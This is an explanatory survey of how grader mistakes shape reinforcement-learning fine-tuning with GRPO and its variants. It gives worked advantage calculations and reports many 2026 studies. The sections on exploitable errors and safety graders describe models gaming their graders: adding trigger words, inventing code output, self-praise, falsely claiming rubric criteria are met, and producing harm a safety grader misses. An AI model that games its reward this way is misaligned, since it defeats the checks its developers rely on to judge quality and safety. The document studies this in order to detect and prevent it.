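DPO learns from a fixed set of labeled pairs, but in much current fine-tuning the model writes new answers during training. It writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model, a program that checks the final answer, or a language model that applies a rubric (a list of criteria). Graders make mistakes too, so we have to decide whether training should emphasize or ignore surprising scores, just as we do with surprising labels.

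A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If r is an answer's score, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose one of eight answers passes and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the passing answer an advantage of 2.65 and each failing answer an advantage of −0.38. If four answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1 and each failing answer has an advantage of −1.

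| Passes out of eight | GRPO, each pass | GRPO, each failure | No division, each pass | No division, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 | −0.88 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives the most weight to the rarest result in a group. A lone pass is an answer that the model rarely gives but the grader marks as correct, so it is the nearest equivalent of a pair that the model ranks opposite to its label. If a share p of a large group passes, each pass gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p falls. In a group of eight, the weight can't exceed √7, or about 2.65.

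If all eight answers are wrong and the grader mistakenly passes one, that answer gets 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

### Changing the emphasis on hard prompts

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate over prompts, while GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so raising a prompt's success rate by one point counts 2.3 times as much at 5% or 95% as at 50%.

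Dropping the division by the standard deviation weakens the emphasis on rare results but doesn't remove it. A lone pass in a group of eight still gets 1.75 times the push of a pass in an evenly split group, down from 2.65 times with the division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that GRPO, even with the division, gives correct answers too little credit on very hard prompts and too much on very easy ones. Group size helps explain this. At a success rate of 1%, the large-group formula gives a pass an advantage of 9.9, but a group of eight can't give it more than 2.65.

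The choice may not matter much in practice. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a billion-parameter model reached 52.6% on grade-school mathematics with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed from each other about as much as they differed from GRPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, on the grounds that it adapts the size of each update to the prompt.

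DAPO, another variant, skips groups in which every answer gets the same score. These groups provide no training signal, so skipping them makes room for prompts that do. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that a group of eight answers contains both passes and failures 99% of the time when the success rate is 50%, but only 34% of the time when it is 5% or 95%.

If a model helps with a dangerous request in all eight answers and the grader correctly fails all eight, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, which depends on differences in grade within a group. This is a serious gap for safety. DPO can still train the model on that prompt, because a developer can supply the refusal. Learning only from its own answers can also protect a model that is already safe. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) notes that GRPO reinforces only behavior the model itself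 produces, so earlier safety training restricts which harmful behaviors it can discover.

### Which prompts help most?

Studies of prompt difficulty seem to disagree here too. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on the 10% of prompts that the starting model failed most often. Performance rose by up to 47%, compared with 3 to 15% when training on easy prompts. But in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training only on hard prompts lowered the average scores of three models by 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points, and training on prompts of medium difficulty worked best. The results of Wibisono and colleagues' oracle study, which also tested GRPO, favored easier examples.

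Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "hard". Pikus and colleagues attribute their result to hard prompts producing both successes and failures throughout training, while the model soon solved the easy ones every time. In the other study, the hard prompts that did damage were ones the model never solved. A prompt with a 5% success rate gives a mixed group a third of the time, but one with a 0.1% success rate does so less than 1% of the time.

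The best difficulty also changes as the model improves. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that easier prompts helped more early in training and harder ones helped more later, once progress had stalled. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), moving from medium to moderately harder prompts improved results, but even harder prompts made them worse in all three runs.

Most of these tests used reasoning problems, where a program can check the answer quite reliably. Hard prompts are riskier with a less reliable grader, because correct answers are rare and mistaken passes can make up a large share of all passes. The table shows this share for a grader that never fails a correct answer.

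| Model's true success rate | Grader passes 1% of wrong answers | Grader passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 16% | 49% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 98% |

### When the grader errs at random

Mistaken passes do less harm than this table suggests if they fall on wrong answers at random. On a prompt that the model never solves, every answer then has the same chance of a pass, so the mistakes add noise to training but don't, on average, push the model toward any kind of answer. GRPO also grades new answers each time, so random errors don't keep recurring in the same place, whereas DPO can memorize a flipped label if it trains on the same data several times.

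*Rate or Fate* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) defines J as the share of correct answers that the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. In large groups, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Training therefore moves toward correct answers if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and moves toward wrong answers if J is negative.

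They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, with eight answers per prompt. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

| Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
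| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

False passes did more harm than false failures at the same J. GRPO's division can explain this. On a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a grader that fails 70% of correct answers passes few answers overall, and GRPO magnifies those rare passes. In a group of eight, this grader makes a correct answer's average push 0.75 higher than a wrong answer's, compared with 0.60 higher for a grader that passes 70% of wrong answers. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that late in training, false passes slow learning less than false failures do, but these runs may have been too short to reach that stage.

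A test with lower error rates gave a similar result. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks with a clean grader, 47.8 with 10% false failures, and 46.8 with 10% false passes.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors mainly slow training down as long as J is positive, but this depends on the setup and the model. Their own equations show that with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training settles at a worse point when J is lower. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a Qwen model lost less than 4 points on a mathematics test when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

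### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The calculation with J assumes that the grader's error rates stay fixed. If its mistakes depend on something in the answer, the model can change how often they occur. Suppose the grader passes any answer that contains a certain phrase. Those answers get positive pushes, so the model uses the phrase more often. Once seven of eight answers contain it, an eighth answer that fails without it gets a push of −2.65. When all eight contain it, every answer passes, and training on that prompt stops whether or not the answers are right. This can't happen when DPO trains on a preference dataset, because the model can't add more mislabeled pairs.

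In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built graders like this for arithmetic problems. One passed any answer containing "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word but still reasoned mostly correctly. Another passed any answer containing "python", and the model began to write code and invent the code's output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy stalled at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean grader. The results differed because answers with "python" tended to be worse than average to begin with, so rewarding the word also rewarded bad arithmetic.

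False failures were much less harmful, even in an extreme case where the grader failed every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words so that the language detector did not classify its answers as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

A grader's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the training outcome. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted wrong answers just above or below the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it gave worse results, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

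These were artificial errors on simple problems. Fewer experiments have tested rubric graders, but the results are similar. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language-model grader a known bias by adding a bonus for one feature, such as self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. It learned to exploit it sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unaltered grader, and 36.1 after training with the grader that rewarded self-praise.

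Ordinary graders can produce the same effect without an added bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and measured the share of those credits that three stronger models all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak grader often gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one of them.

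But a better grader can't fix a bad rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers overall. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate and less concise. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric. At one point, all eight answers received full credit on 41% of prompts, so the rubric scores for those prompts were useless for separating good answers from bad.

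### Safety graders

Few of these experiments concern safety. Gupta and Joshi found that most of the studies that trained a model used mathematical tasks. The best direct evidence comes from *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with Jev, a commercial grader that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 answers that people had labeled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless answer. When Kumar and colleagues compared their safety judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels, 13 of the 14 disagreements were unsafe answers that the judge called safe. Safety graders like these err mostly by passing harmful answers, which a model can exploit during training.

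Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. The reward was either Jev's estimated probability that the answer was harmless or that probability rounded to 0 or 1. They then used a separate safety model to find harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed.

| Reward | Run | Confidently passed harm, first 50 steps | Steps 150 to 299 | Successful attacks on HarmBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
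| Probability | 1 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Probability | 2 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 2 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |

The middle columns are percentages of all answers to harmful prompts. The rounded reward increased the harm that Jev missed, even though it looks like an improvement on HarmBench, where 28.7% of attacks succeeded before training.

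Rounding removes useful information. An answer with a 45% chance of being harmful gets the same reward as one with a 1% chance, so training doesn't push the model away from borderline answers. Rounding also gave every answer in a group the same score in 92% of groups on harmful prompts, compared with 70 to 75% for the probability reward. But with finer scores, GRPO may train on trivial differences in the grader's confidence, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a group whose scores differ slightly as much total spread as one whose scores differ greatly.

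The probability reward also made answers to ordinary questions worse, because it scored responses to harmless prompts only on whether the model refused. Adding a helpfulness score for those prompts fixed this on Llama. The trained model's answers then beat the original model's in more than half of comparisons, and HarmBench attacks succeeded at most 3.3% of the time.

The amount of missed harm is uncertain. Two human annotators checked 60 answers that Jev had passed and the separate safety model had flagged, and the final label was "harmful" for only 13%. The annotators often disagreed, and they checked only runs with the probability reward. The evidence for the rise under the rounded reward therefore comes only from other models' judgments, although a second safety model also found the rise in both runs.

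### Correcting the grader's errors

The correction behind rDPO has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning if the developer knows the grader's error rates. Suppose the grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, so J is 0.7. Replacing each score r with (r − 0.1)/0.7 turns a pass into 1.29 and a failure into −0.14. Correct answers then score 1 on average, and wrong ones score 0. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which completely undoes this change. Gupta and Joshi note that such corrections have to come after this normalization.

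Another correction needs only the rate of false failures, which a developer can estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders. Even when given the true error rates, the method failed if the wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes. None of the studies they surveyed tested these corrections against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

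Discarding doubtful grades may work slightly better than correcting for noise. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) compares noise correction with a method that trains only on grades that meet a preset standard of reliability. The selective method's accuracy was 1.6 to 2.0 points higher under five kinds of error, including errors that two graders shared. It used about 40% of the data, while noise correction used at least 80%.

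*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes trusting a grader's failures while treating its passes as unlabeled. This approach suits a safety grader that misses harm but rarely raises false alarms. But it can't discourage harm the grader never flags, and graders differ greatly in how much they catch. In the paper's measurements, tests of computer code flagged 82 to 91% of wrong answers, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9 to 13%.

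Developers can also make the grader harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in a rubric before training starts, and describes another method that leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the rubric varies between steps. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader every tenth step largely fixed the runs that had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

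Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that real quality has stopped improving, and it doesn't require a better grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as real quality, while the grader's scores kept rising.

GRPO also makes it easy to find the passes most worth checking, because they are the lone passes on hard prompts. If the model's true success rate is 1% and the grader passes 5% of wrong answers, only 17% of passes are correct. Checking those passes with a second grader that has the same error rate would raise that to 80% if the two graders' mistakes were independent. In safety grading, the mistakes may not be independent. The audit by Lee and colleagues identified ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently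 passed, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one.
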